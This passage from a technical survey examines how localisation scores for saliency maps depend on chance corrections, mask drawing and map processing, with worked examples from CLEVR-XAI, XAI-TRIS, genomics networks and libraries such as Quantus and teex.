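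The two corrections can lead to different conclusions about whether a method has improved. The table applies both to the CLEVR-XAI mass scores, using a = 0.026 for all targets and a = 0.061 for large ones. The true fraction for large targets is somewhat higher, and using it would slightly lower the values in the last column, especially the ratios.

| Method and score | All targets | Large targets |
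|---|---|---|
| Gradient, mass accuracy | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Gradient, divided by a | 19 | 13 |
| Gradient, adjusted | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients, mass accuracy | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients, divided by a | 27 | 13 |
| Integrated Gradients, adjusted | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Both methods score worse on large targets by the ratio but better by the adjusted score. The improvement is almost exactly as large as it was before the correction, because chance was not the main reason that large masks score higher. The adjustment removes the score that noise would get, but not the effect of a faint background or an easier scene.

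The gradient still overtakes Integrated Gradients under either correction. On any one image, all methods are scored against the same mask and have the same chance level, so correcting for chance cannot change their order. It can change the order of their average scores by giving some images more weight. The ratio gives the smallest mask in CLEVR-XAI 51 times the weight of the largest, whereas the adjusted score gives the largest 1.14 times the weight of the smallest. Chance correction is mainly useful for comparing scores across datasets or mask sizes.

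The adjusted score also assumes that a perfect map would score 1. If a fixed threshold lowers the maximum, as keeping only the top quarter of the pixels does for IoU, the denominator should be that maximum minus π. The correction doesn't help if a metric is too lenient for other reasons. For example, the map that ranked the wrong object first had a ROC area of 0.97, and its adjusted score is still 0.94.

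### A chance correction in genomics

Han and Kim applied the adjusted score to networks that take DNA sequences as input instead of images. A transcription factor is a protein that helps switch genes on or off by attaching to DNA, usually at a short pattern of letters called its motif. Each network takes 512 letters and predicts whether one particular factor binds there. Han and Kim computed Integrated Gradients for every letter, found the motif-length stretch with the highest total, and measured the share of the motif it covered, which they call the recovery.

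For a motif of length L placed at random in a window of N letters, the chance level is

π = L / (N − L + 1)

The denominator counts the possible positions, as in the calculation for a patch and the central pixel. Across 268 factors, π ranges from 0.012 to 0.043 because motifs are 6 to 21 letters long. Motifs also cluster near the middle of the windows. Using their actual positions raises the chance level for the factor CTCF from 0.039 to 0.070, so here too a control based only on where the evidence tends to be scores higher than noise.

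An earlier audit sorted five factors into three classes by how well attribution recovered their motifs. Han and Kim trained new networks for the same factors and corrected each recovery score using the position-based chance level.

| Factor | Class in the earlier audit | Recovery | Chance level | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | good | 0.586 | 0.070 | 0.555 |
| GATA1 | degraded | 0.502 | 0.044 | 0.479 |
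| MAX | good | 0.339 | 0.036 | 0.314 |
| TBP | close to absent | 0.013 | 0.053 | −0.042 |
| SP1 | close to absent | 0.009 | 0.048 | −0.041 |

GATA1 comes out ahead of MAX, so Han and Kim conclude that the three classes collapse into two: three factors with recovery above chance and two without. The two-way split is convincing, since the groups are far apart. But the correction deserves less of the credit than the paper gives it, because GATA1 was already ahead of MAX in the uncorrected column. The new networks changed the order. (The paper's limitations section says that these values come from a published plot, but its main text and other tables give them as measurements on the new networks.)

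Han and Kim also divided the audit's values by the chance levels. With chance levels for uniformly placed motifs, the ratios are 15.3 for CTCF, 15.4 for MAX and 13.3 for GATA1. Multiplying these ratios by the chance levels gives original recoveries of about 0.59, 0.31 and 0.29, so GATA1's recovery was only slightly lower than MAX's. With the position-based chance levels, GATA1 has the highest ratio at 6.6, and the other two are both 6.2. The choice of chance level affects the order, but these differences are small, and Han and Kim make no claim about the order.

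Retraining the networks also changed the scores. GATA1's adjusted score ranged from 0.27 to 0.49 over five runs, although the networks' accuracy barely changed. Its lowest score was below all three of MAX's. Correcting for chance doesn't remove this source of error, and the confidence interval from a single run doesn't include it.

The correction is most useful for TBP and SP1. A recovery of 1 per cent is less than a map that ignores the sequence would score, so it is not evidence of even a weak trace of the motif. Han and Kim treat the slightly negative values as uninformative rather than as evidence that the maps avoid the motif. The attribution method may not be at fault. The TBP network gave random DNA an average score of 0.983 and real binding sites only 0.745, so it evidently can produce high scores without the motif, and a faithful map would be unlikely to highlight it.

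### Size bands and the best control

Reporting scores separately for each size band needs no formula. It revealed the reversal in the edited photographs, which neither chance correction would have revealed because both maps were scored against the same masks. However, some bands contain very few images. Only four photographs have edits of up to 1 per cent, for example. Banding also doesn't separate the effect of size from the effects of things that vary with it, such as position and difficulty. A planted benchmark can avoid both problems by placing the same evidence at several sizes in each scene, and Kuturin and colleagues propose three mask sizes per photograph for a future version of their set.

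The remaining approach is to report each method's margin over the best trivial control. Kuturin and colleagues average the difference between the method and the control across images, and count the method as working only if the confidence interval for that average lies above zero. Their 368 photographs show 217 scenes, so in their main analysis they resample whole scenes to compute the interval. Treating every photograph as independent made some intervals far too narrow.

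A method's margin depends heavily on which control it is compared with. In average precision, the region ensemble scores 0.296 above noise but only 0.004 above the centred blob. In mass accuracy, occlusion scores 0.119 above noise and 0.035 above the edge filter. In the pointing game, no method that returned a usable map for every photograph beat the edge filter. The best control also varies. In an earlier run on 100 of the photographs, the centred blob narrowly beat the edge filter at pointing. A benchmark should therefore include several controls and report all of them.

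A method can produce correct maps and still beat a control by only a small margin. If the planted evidence is a grey square on a soft background, both an edge filter and a correct map will highlight it. The designer can separate the two by adding other squares unrelated to the label. The edge filter will highlight these too, but a correct map of a network that relies on the planted square will not.

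## How much depends on how the mask is drawn?

Every CLEVR-XAI scene contains distractors, which are the objects that the question is not about. Arras and colleagues scored the maps for simple questions against two masks, one covering only the target object and the other covering every object. The network and the maps stayed the same, so any difference in score comes from the mask.

| Method | Mass, target | Mass, all objects | Rank, target | Rank, all objects |
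|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.39 |

On mass accuracy, LRP scores 0.14 higher than Integrated Gradients with the target mask but 0.01 lower with the all-objects mask. The target mask tests whether the map picks out the right object, while the all-objects mask tests only whether it avoids the background, which Arras and colleagues call a weak sanity check. Integrated Gradients puts more of its mass on the wrong objects than LRP does, and that mass counts as correct under the all-objects mask.

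The 0.97 may also be partly due to the choice of baseline image. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, and the best baseline in these tests was a uniform grey, the average colour of the training images. The floor is also grey, so its pixels get values near zero almost regardless of the network. With a black baseline, mass accuracy on the target fell from 0.71 to 0.27.

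Enlarging the mask can never lower mass accuracy, but it can lower rank accuracy, because K grows with the mask. Suppose a map ranks the target's 428 pixels first and everything else at random. The all-objects mask averages 2,654 pixels, which leaves 2,226 places in the top K, and random ranking fills about 310 of them with pixels inside the mask. The rank accuracy is then (428 + 310)/2,654, or 0.28, even though the map is perfect by the target mask. So SmoothGrad's 0.34 and VarGrad's 0.29 do not indicate bad maps. Grad-CAM rises from last of the seven methods to fourth under the all-objects mask.

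The target mask is the better test of these maps, though it may be slightly too strict. A network almost has to process the other objects to find the only tiny cyan sphere, so a little relevance on them could be correct.

### Masks for complex questions

For complex questions, Arras and colleagues built four nested masks from the steps of the question's program. In one example, the program selects the shiny objects, picks out the only sphere among them, and then finds the other objects of the same size.

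- **Unique** contains only objects that the program had to single out, here the small brown sphere.
- **Unique first-non-empty** works backwards from the answer and adds the first set of objects it meets, here the other small objects.
- **Union** adds every set that any step returned, which brings in a large shiny cylinder.
- **All objects** ignores the question.

| Mask | Mean objects | Mean pixels | LRP, mass | Integrated Gradients, mass | Integrated Gradients, rank | Guided Backprop, rank |
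|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | 2.0 | 837 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Unique first-non-empty | 2.5 | 1,042 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Union | 4.8 | 1,958 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| All objects | 6.5 | 2,650 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

Arras and colleagues note that the order of the methods stays largely the same across the masks, but the gaps between methods change a lot. LRP's lead over Integrated Gradients in mass accuracy shrinks from 0.15 on the first mask to 0.04 on the third. On rank accuracy, Integrated Gradients is level with Guided Backprop on the narrowest mask and 0.14 ahead on Union.

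Which mask is right depends on how the network answers the question. Union is the fairest if the network follows the same steps as the program, but it may not. Union also contains about three quarters of the objects in the average scene, so it is a weak test of whether a map selects the right ones. Unique is stricter, but about a tenth of the questions have no Unique mask because their programs never single out an object.

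### Boxes and outlines

Many image datasets mark objects with bounding boxes instead of outlines. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) computes rank accuracy on ImageNet's boxes and acknowledges that they can contain irrelevant areas, particularly around non-rectangular objects. It uses only boxes that cover less than 33 per cent of the image, which leaves 11,849 images.

Scoring against a bounding box instead of the shape's outline can give a coarse map a higher IoU than a precise one. In the linear task of XAI-TRIS, the T has 256 pixels, ignoring its blurred edges, and its box is 24 by 16, or 384 pixels. A map that is even over the T and zero elsewhere gets an IoU of 0.67 against the box, while a coarser map that fills the whole box gets 1.00. Both get a mass accuracy of 1.00, so that metric cannot distinguish them. Against the outline, the precise map gets 1.00 on both metrics and the coarse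 map gets 0.67 on both.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), which compares 13 attribution methods on 8 networks, uses a different mask for each of its two metrics. It scores the pointing game on the tight box around each object, which covers 59 per cent of the image on average, and mass accuracy on the object's exact outline. If the two scores disagree, the difference could come from the mask or the formula.

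### From the drawing to the pixel grid

Even an exact outline leaves open which pixels to include. In XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues blur each shape with a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. In theory the blur spreads the shape over the whole image, so they drop values below 5 per cent of the maximum. Along a straight edge, this keeps about two extra rows of pixels. The mask of the T grows from 256 pixels to roughly 430, although the added pixels carry a much weaker signal than the interior. A faithful map may give them low values, which does not reduce mass accuracy but can lower IoU.

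CLEVR-XAI's masks grow relative to the objects because of how they are resized. The scenes are scaled down from 320 by 480 pixels to 128 by 128 for the network. Arras and colleagues scale the masks down in the same way and keep every pixel with a value above zero, so the mask includes the slightly blurred border of the object. If this rule adds half a pixel all round, a round mask of 679 pixels, the average for large objects, would have about 634 without it, and the smallest mask, with 40 pixels, would have about 30.

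The map and the mask must also use the same coordinates. In the study of edited photographs, 98 of the 368 masks lie partly outside the central square that the network receives. When Kuturin and colleagues stretched each map over the whole frame, their region ensemble had an average precision of 0.398, compared with 0.497 for the centred blob. After they placed the maps inside the square, the scores were 0.489 and 0.491 respectively, so most of the gap had come from misalignment.

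### One pixel on a small mask and a large one

The same drawing error matters much more for a small mask than for a large one. Widening a square with sides of n pixels by one pixel on every side gives a square with sides of n + 2, so the IoU between the two is n²/(n + 2)². The table shows this IoU for squares close in size to the smallest and largest masks for simple questions in CLEVR-XAI.

| Square | After widening | Added pixels | IoU | IoU of the outer three rows |
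|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 8 by 8 | 28 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 45 by 45 | 47 by 47 | 184 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The large square gains more pixels but loses far less IoU. Cheng, Girshick and colleagues (2021) explain in *Boundary IoU* that this happens because a shape's interior grows with the square of its size, while its contour grows linearly. A larger object can therefore have more wrong pixels per unit of contour at the same IoU.

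People apparently outline large objects as carefully as small ones, so there is little reason for IoU to tolerate larger boundary errors on large objects. Cheng and colleagues cite an older study in which two people's contours of the same object seldom differed by more than 1 per cent of the image diagonal, whatever the object's size. In their own example, two annotators outlined a fridge and a wing with similar precision, but the IoU between the two outlines was 0.97 for the fridge and 0.81 for the wing, which has less than a hundredth of the fridge's area.

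Their remedy, Boundary IoU, computes IoU using only the pixels of each shape that lie close to its own contour. The last column of the table does this with the outermost three rows of each square, and the size effect disappears. On the fridge and the wing, Boundary IoU gives 0.87 and 0.81. It is less suitable for scoring saliency maps because it ignores the interior. A map that marked only an object's outline could get a perfect score, as a ring can against a disc. Cheng and colleagues suggest taking the lower of IoU and Boundary IoU to prevent this.

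Mass accuracy penalizes a correct map when the mask is too small, but not when it is too large. If the evidence fills the 6 by 6 square and the designer draws an 8 by 8 mask around it, a map spread evenly over the evidence still scores 1.00. If the evidence fills the 8 by 8 square and the mask covers only 6 by 6, such a map scores 0.56. A designer who reports mass accuracy and is unsure about the edge will penalize correct maps less by drawing the mask slightly too large.

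### A margin for edges

There is also reason to widen accurately drawn masks, because a network can detect an edge by subtracting the pixel just outside a shape from the pixel just inside it. Half the mass of an absolute-value gradient map then lies outside an exact mask, as with a suppressor, even though the map describes the network correctly.

*XAI-Units* includes a contour around the shape in its masks, 3 pixels wide by default. *XRAI* (2019), an attribution method that ranks whole segments of an image, widens each segment by 5 pixels because values on the two sides of a thin edge often belong together. *Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design* (2025) widens and then blurs the masks it uses to decide which pixels get positive values, since a network's responses tend to extend a little beyond an object. The paper reports that this made only small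 differences to its measurements and mostly improved how the maps looked.

A margin can also hide real errors. If we widen the 2 by 2 mask in our small example by one pixel on each side, it becomes 4 by 4 and covers the whole ring of map R. R's mass accuracy rises from 0.29 to 1.00. Maps P and Q stay at 0.87 and 0.77, provided their stray pixels lie farther out, so R moves from last place to first. The new order is right if the ring comes from edge detection, but if it comes from enlarging a coarse grid, the margin is hiding an error in the map.

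The width of a margin added around the mask has to suit the mask's size. Adding three pixels on every side quadruples the area of a 6 by 6 square but increases that of a 45 by 45 square by only 28 per cent. Kuturin and colleagues' protocol avoids choosing whether the border counts. It divides the image into the core of the mask, a narrow ring along its edge and everything outside, and reports the share of the saliency map's mass in each. The ring extends 1 per cent of the image's shorter side in each direction from the edge.

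Shadows are harder to handle because they can stretch well beyond any reasonable margin. Arras and colleagues left them out of CLEVR-XAI's masks but kept them in the scenes for realistic lighting. They also argue that the network has to focus on the objects themselves because neighbouring objects often overlap. If every object stood alone, the network could learn shapes partly from the empty floor around them, and the mask would need to include some of that floor.

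### Evidence where nothing is visible

The masks for the linear and multiplicative tasks of XAI-TRIS cover the positions of both the T and the L, although each image contains only one of them. Clark and colleagues include the empty position because a network can use the absence of a shape to classify an image. For example, a network that checks only the T's position identifies an L by finding no T there, so a faithful map highlights the empty position. If the mask covered only the visible shape, faithful maps for this network would have a mass accuracy of 0 on every L image and 1 on every T image. The attribution method would average 0.5 despite always being right. With both positions in the mask, it scores 1 on every image.

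However, the wider mask doesn't suit all attribution methods equally. For a linear model, the gradient at a pixel is the model's weight there, so the gradient map is the same whether or not a shape is present. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gives the weight times the pixel's value. At the empty place, the pixel values are only background noise, so the map there can be weak or patchy even when the model relies on that place.

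This mask rule also requires the missing shape to have a known position. In the moved-and-rotated task, the missing shape could have been anywhere, so Clark and colleagues include only the visible shape in the mask, even though the absence of the other may be informative. The XOR task doesn't have this problem because both shapes are always visible.

CLEVR-XAI has the same difficulty with complex questions that ask whether some object exists. When the answer is "no", no object matches the description, and the network has to rule out everything in the scene. Arras and colleagues drop these questions instead of deciding what the mask should be. That keeps ambiguous masks out of the scores but leaves untested how well the methods explain an answer based on absence.

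### When the evidence leaves its mask

XAI-TRIS computes the mask from the same shape that it adds to the image. An AI editing tool, however, may change pixels outside the region it was told to edit, so a mask of that region may miss some of the changes. Kuturin and colleagues checked for this by comparing each edited photograph with the original.

| Editing tool | Photographs | Median share of the changed area outside the mask |
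|---|---|---|
| gpt-image-2 | 183 | 34.5% |
| flux | 135 | 1.14% |
| bria | 50 | 0.19% |
| All three | 368 | 17.5% |

A map spread evenly over the changed pixels would have a mass accuracy of about 0.66 on a typical gpt-image-2 photograph and above 0.99 on a typical bria one. The combined median of 17.5 per cent is not typical of any of the three tools. In 37 photographs, more of the change fell outside the mask than inside it.

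The size of the changes matters too. In the median photograph, pixel values differed from the original by 59.0 levels out of 255 inside the mask and by 1.58 outside. The network may well respond even to the faint changes outside the mask, because it is meant to detect traces of AI generation, which can also be faint and spread over the frame. Such changes would probably not harm a network that recognises objects. In 15 photographs the tool appears to have redrawn the entire frame, but excluding these changed none of the study's conclusions.

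The leakage also complicates the comparison by edit size. The region ensemble beat the centred blob on edits that cover 1 to 5 per cent of the frame, but 78 of those 101 edits come from gpt-image-2. The masks are therefore loosest in the group where an attribution method did best against the control, and the data cannot fully separate the effect of edit size from the effect of the tool.

Kuturin and colleagues had planned a stricter procedure in which they would paste the edited region back into the original photograph, check that every pixel outside it was unchanged, and store separate masks for the requested region, the pasted region and the pixels that changed. They instead assembled the released set from existing collections, and it contains only the mask for the requested region.

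## How does processing the map change its score?

Maps P, Q and R have one non-negative number per pixel, but few attribution methods produce maps in that form. The gradient of a colour image has three signed numbers per pixel, and Grad-CAM produces a coarse grid. Before scoring, a benchmark may merge the colour channels, deal with negative values, enlarge or smooth the map, cap extreme values and rescale the rest. Each of these steps can change the score, even if the model and attribution method stay the same.

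### One negative pixel

Suppose map Q has one extra background pixel at −6. It then has four mask pixels at 5, the stray pixel at 6, the new one at −6, and 94 pixels at zero.

| Processing | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | IoU at half the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set negative values to zero | 20/26 = 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Take absolute values | 20/32 = 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Keep the signs | 20/20 = 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
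| Min-max scaling of the signed map | 3.67/51.67 = 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.04 |

The mass accuracy is 1.00 only because the two background errors cancel in the total. If the new pixel had a value of −10, the score would be 20/16 = 1.25, above the supposed maximum of 1.

Min-max scaling moves the pixel at −6 to 0 and the stray pixel to 1, which raises each of the 94 blank pixels from 0 to 0.5. The blank pixels now account for 47 of the map's total of 51.67, so the score falls almost to the chance level of 0.04. The IoU drops sharply because the blank pixels equal half the maximum and the threshold includes pixels at that value. Keeping only pixels above half the maximum would still give an IoU of 0.80.

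Min-max scaling can also lower the score of a map with no misplaced positive values. If a map is uniform over the average CLEVR-XAI mask and has one negative pixel equal in magnitude to its peak, scaling lowers its mass accuracy from 1.00 (on positive values) to 0.05. Taking absolute values first prevents this. The smallest value in Q is then 0, so min-max scaling only divides the map by 6 and the score stays at 0.63.

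Whether to drop negative values or take absolute values depends on what the negative values mean. In Integrated Gradients and LRP, a negative value marks a pixel that counted against the class. Dropping these pixels gives a map of what supported the class, while taking absolute values gives a map of everything that affected its score. Absolute values are safer for gradients, because a gradient's sign shows only whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the class score. If the evidence is a dark shape on a bright background, the gradient can be negative across the whole shape, and dropping negative values would remove the shape from the map.

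### Which operations leave a score unchanged?

| Operation | Pointing game | Rank accuracy | ROC area, average precision | IoU at a fraction of the maximum | Mass accuracy | Earth mover's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive constant | same | same | same | same | same | same |
| Square a non-negative map | same | same | same | can change | can change | can change |
| Add a constant | same | same | same | can change | can change | can change |
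| Set negative values to zero | same if any value is positive | same if at least K values are positive | can change | same if any value is positive | can change | can change |
| Take absolute values | can change | can change | can change | can change | can change | same |
| Cap the highest values | can change | same if at most K pixels end up at the cap | can change | can change | can change | can change |
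| Smooth or enlarge | can change | can change | can change | can change | can change | can change |

Taking the absolute value of each pixel in the map doesn't change the earth mover's score, but only because the XAI-TRIS version of the score already does this. When IoU is computed on the K highest-valued pixels, processing the map affects it in the same way as rank accuracy.

Any strictly increasing transformation leaves the order-based scores unchanged because it preserves the pixels' ranking. Mass accuracy is much more sensitive. If an image has one mask pixel with value x and one other pixel with value y, its mass accuracy is x/(x + y). If processing replaces every value v with g(v), the score stays the same only if g(x)/g(y) = x/y. For this to hold for all positive x and y, g must multiply every value by the same constant.

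Dividing a map by its maximum therefore changes none of these scores. Another scaling function in Quantus also leaves them unchanged. It makes the map's average squared value equal to one so that users can compare distances between methods.

Min-max scaling also leaves the score unchanged if the map's smallest value is already zero. Otherwise, it removes a constant background. Suppose a map is 1 inside a CLEVR-XAI mask of average size and 0.5 everywhere else. Its mass accuracy is 0.05 before min-max scaling and 1.00 after it. RISE maps can have such a background, because every pixel is visible in some of the random masks that RISE averages.

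Capping mainly affects maps with stray peaks. If we cap map Q at 5, its mass accuracy rises from 0.77 to 0.80. Five pixels then tie for the maximum, four of them in the mask, so the pointing game result depends on how the software handles ties.

### Merging three colour channels

Arras and colleagues found no consensus on how to pool channel values, so they tried ten rules on CLEVR-XAI and reported each method's best result for each metric. Four of the ten set negative channel values to zero and then apply one of the other rules. The table shows four of the rules applied to two pixels.

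| Pooling rule | Channels 4, −4, 0 | Channels 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, with a negative result set to zero | 0 | 3 |
| Largest absolute value (max-norm) | 4 | 1 |
| Sum of squares (squared L2 norm) | 32 | 3 |
| Sum of squares of the positive channels | 16 | 3 |

A network that compares red with green could produce the first pixel's values, which have opposite signs. Summing the channels cancels them to zero, while the other three rules rank this pixel above the second. The example code in a Quantus ImageNet tutorial sums the channels, so opposite signs cancel unless the user asks for absolute gradients.

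For mass accuracy, the squared L2 norm worked best, sometimes with only the positive channels. For rank accuracy, max-norm worked best for every method that needed pooling. Grad-CAM needed no pooling because its maps already have one non-negative value per pixel.

Arras and colleagues chose the rules using the same questions and masks that they used for the published scores on simple questions. With ten rules and almost 40,000 questions, there is little risk that a rule scored best by chance. But a method's mass accuracy and rank accuracy are computed from differently processed maps, so a gap between them comes partly from the processing.

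Squaring also changes what mass accuracy means. The values from Integrated Gradients add up to a difference in class score, but their squares don't. The 71 per cent mass accuracy of Integrated Gradients in CLEVR-XAI is the target's share of the *squared* positive values, and the target's share of the class score could be quite different.

### Why squaring favours a peaked map

Squaring the map widens the gap between high and low values, so it would raise the mass accuracy of the earlier map with a faint background from 0.34 to 0.96.

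Raising a map to a power helps only if its highest values are inside the mask. Here are the mass accuracies of the original P, Q and R as the power increases.

| Map | As it stands | Squared | Fourth power | Very high power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Q | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0 |
| R | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 1 |

The last column matches the pointing game, where P and R are hits and Q is a miss. At a very high power, only the highest-valued pixels contribute to the total, so squaring moves mass accuracy part of the way towards the pointing game.

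Some CLEVR-XAI maps were squared more than once. For the plain gradient, the variant with the best mass accuracy squares each derivative, and the pooling rule then squares the result. The published mass accuracy of 0.49 therefore comes from a map of fourth powers, while the rank accuracy of 0.34 comes from unsquared gradients.

We can estimate the size of this effect from the earlier two-value model of the gradient map, which put the background at about 2.8 per cent of the level in the mask. If that is a ratio of fourth powers, the ratio for the unprocessed gradients is its fourth root, or 41 per cent, and their mass accuracy would be only about 0.06. This estimate is rough because real maps are far less even than the model, but much of the gradient's score clearly comes from the processing.

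The double squaring may also help explain why mass accuracy varied so much between questions. SmoothGrad's best variant averages squared gradients, and VarGrad's variance also uses squares, so the pooling rule squared both a second time. These two and the plain gradient had the largest standard deviations of the seven methods.

### Settings in recent papers and software

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (August 2026) takes the absolute value of every map and then applies min-max scaling. *Playing the Network Backward* (May 2026), which derives new attribution methods from game theory, uses different Quantus settings for different metrics. It takes absolute values and divides by the maximum for mass accuracy and top-k intersection, but does not rescale for the pointing game. Under both procedures, map Q with its extra negative pixel would have a mass accuracy of 0.63. The scores would differ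 for a map whose smallest absolute value is well above zero, because only min-max scaling subtracts that minimum.

Trędowicz and colleagues count only positive mass, which gives 0.77 for the same map. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which scores maps of disturbances in electrical signals, requires non-negative maps and converts signed ones before scoring. That requirement alone doesn't determine the score, since both 0.63 and 0.77 come from non-negative versions of Q.

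Dividing the map by its maximum is useful when a metric adds a small constant to its denominator. *Playing the Network Backward* adds 10⁻⁹ to the denominator of mass accuracy to avoid dividing by zero. After rescaling, the map's total is at least 1, so the constant is negligible. Without rescaling, the constant would halve the score of a gradient map whose total was 10⁻⁹.

Quantus' *Getting Started* guide warns that normalization and the treatment of signs can significantly affect results, and that default settings differ between metrics. By default, Quantus keeps the signs and normalizes the map for both the ROC area and Focus, a score based on mosaics of four images. A strictly increasing rescaling cannot change the ROC area, but taking absolute values can. For Q with the negative pixel the difference is tiny (0.99 with signs, 0.98 with absolute values), but it can be large when many mask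 pixels are negative, as Bykov and colleagues showed with handwritten digits. If a paper reports only "Quantus with default settings", its metrics may have been computed on different versions of each map.

Another Python library, teex, accepts maps scaled either from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1. To compute precision, recall and F1, it keeps every pixel above a threshold, which is 0.01 by default. If we scale the signed map Q to between −1 and 1 by dividing it by its largest absolute value, teex keeps five pixels and the precision is 0.80. If we instead use min-max scaling to put the same map between 0 and 1, teex keeps 99 pixels and the precision is 0.04.

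By default, teex scores maps by ROC area, and its documentation is inconsistent about whether the threshold also applies to that score. If it does, the ROC area of the min-max version falls from 0.99 to 0.51.

### Scoring positive and negative values separately

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, object that pooling often discards the sign, so that evidence against a class counts the same as evidence for it. Their alternative, dual-polarity precision, expects positive values inside the mask and negative values outside it:

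- P₊ is the positive mass inside the mask divided by all positive mass.
- P₋ is the negative mass outside the mask divided by all negative mass, counting negative values by their size.
- Dual-polarity precision is (P₊ + P₋)/2.

For Q with the extra pixel, P₊ is 0.77. P₋ is 1.00 because the only negative pixel lies outside the mask. The score is 0.88. A map of signed noise has P₊ = a and P₋ = 1 − a on average, so the score's chance level is 0.5 for any mask size. This makes results on different datasets easier to compare.

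However, many well-localized maps also score 0.5, no better than noise. Suppose the mask contains the same share p of the positive mass and of the negative mass. Then P₊ = p and P₋ = 1 − p, so their average is 0.5 for any p, even when the whole map lies inside the mask (p = 1). A network that detects edges can easily produce equal shares, with positive values on one side of an edge and negative values on the other.

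Cedro and Chlebus tested 11 networks on chest X-rays of COVID patients, X-rays of collapsed lungs and pet photographs. For the gradient, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP (a relative of Integrated Gradients with random baselines), every average was between 0.495 and 0.504. Yet on the COVID images, the gradient's rank accuracy was 0.25 to 0.30, against a chance level of about 0.18, so its maps did favour the mask.

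Cedro and Chlebus call the metric theoretically sound but say it distinguishes little for these methods in their setting. The problem seems to be the formula, at least for methods whose positive and negative values occur close together. Feature Permutation, which shuffles square patches between images and measures the change in performance, reached 0.61 on the COVID images.

Methods with no negative values, such as Grad-CAM, have a P₋ of 0, so even a perfect map scores only 0.5, the same as signed noise. Cedro and Chlebus point out this ceiling but give the baseline for such methods as 0. Positive noise actually scores *a*/2, because on average a fraction *a* of its mass lies inside the mask.

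| Images | Average mask fraction | Chance level for positive maps | Grad-CAM, lowest to highest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID X-rays | 0.181 | 0.091 | 0.097 to 0.149 |
| Pet photographs | 0.297 | 0.149 | 0.155 to 0.225 |
| Collapsed lungs | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.007 to 0.010 |

The paper describes Grad-CAM's scores on the pet photographs as clearly above the baseline, which is true for the best network, but the weakest network's scores are hardly better than noise. Reporting P₊ and P₋ separately would avoid the ceiling and show which of the two a method's score comes from.

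### Smoothing and coarse grids

Smoothing can turn a miss in the pointing game into a hit while lowering mass accuracy. Replacing each pixel of the original map Q with the average of itself and its eight neighbours does both, assuming that the stray pixel is several pixels from the mask and the border. Each mask pixel has the other three in its neighbourhood, so its value becomes 20/9, or 2.2. The stray pixel falls to 6/9, or 0.67. The map's maximum is now in the mask, and rank accuracy rises from 0.75 to 1.00. But more than half of the mask's mass has moved outside it, so mass accuracy falls from 0.77 to 0.34.

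The loss is smaller for larger masks. If a map is uniform inside a square mask n pixels wide and zero outside it, this smoothing leaves (1 − 2/(3n))² of the mass inside the mask. That is 0.44 for our 2 by 2 mask, 0.79 for a 6 by 6 mask and 0.97 for a 45 by 45 mask.

Smoothing doesn't always improve the pointing game score. Suppose the evidence is a single pixel at 10 and the background contains a 3 by 3 block at 2. A 3 by 3 mean filter lowers the evidence pixel to 1.1 but leaves the centre of the block at 2, so a hit becomes a miss. Smoothing favours compact patches over isolated pixels, which is appropriate only if the evidence is a patch.

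Enlarging a coarse grid has a similar effect. On CLEVR-XAI, Grad-CAM's 7 by 7 grid has cells about 18 pixels wide. Arras and colleagues enlarge it by bilinear interpolation, which turns one active cell into a tent-shaped peak that slopes down to zero about 18 pixels away in each direction. If this peak is at the centre of a square target, the pointing game scores a hit whatever the target's size, but mass accuracy depends heavily on that size.

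| Target in CLEVR-XAI | Pixels | Mass accuracy of one centred cell |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 40 | 0.10 |
| Average small object | 189 | 0.37 |
| Average target | 428 | 0.66 |
| Largest | 2,040 | 1.00 |

Grad-CAM's actual average was 0.09, so the coarse grid is only part of the explanation. Its maps must also have been off centre, spread over several cells or on the wrong object.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* shows the same contrast on photographs. On two networks with 7 by 7 grids, Grad-CAM scored 1.00 in the pointing game but had only 51 and 60 per cent of its mass on the object, although some of the gap comes from the stricter mask used for mass. On ResNet50, SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy images instead of neighbouring pixels, raised the plain gradient's pointing game score from 0.82 to 0.97 but its mass accuracy only from 0.44 to 0.46.

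A published picture may also be smoother than the map that was scored. Arras and colleagues blur each map for the overlays in their paper, using a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 2 per cent of the image size (about 2.6 pixels), but they compute the scores without this blur.

### Blank maps and ties

An attribution method sometimes returns zero for every pixel. The score of such a map depends almost entirely on the software.

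| Metric and rule | Score of a blank map |
|---|---|
| Pointing game, first maximum in reading order | miss, unless the mask includes the top left corner |
| Pointing game, any tied maximum may count | hit |
| Mass accuracy | undefined, or 0 with a small constant in the denominator |
| ROC area | 0.5 |
| Average precision, ties treated as one block | a |
| IoU, pixels that reach half the maximum | a |
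| IoU, pixels above half the maximum | 0 |

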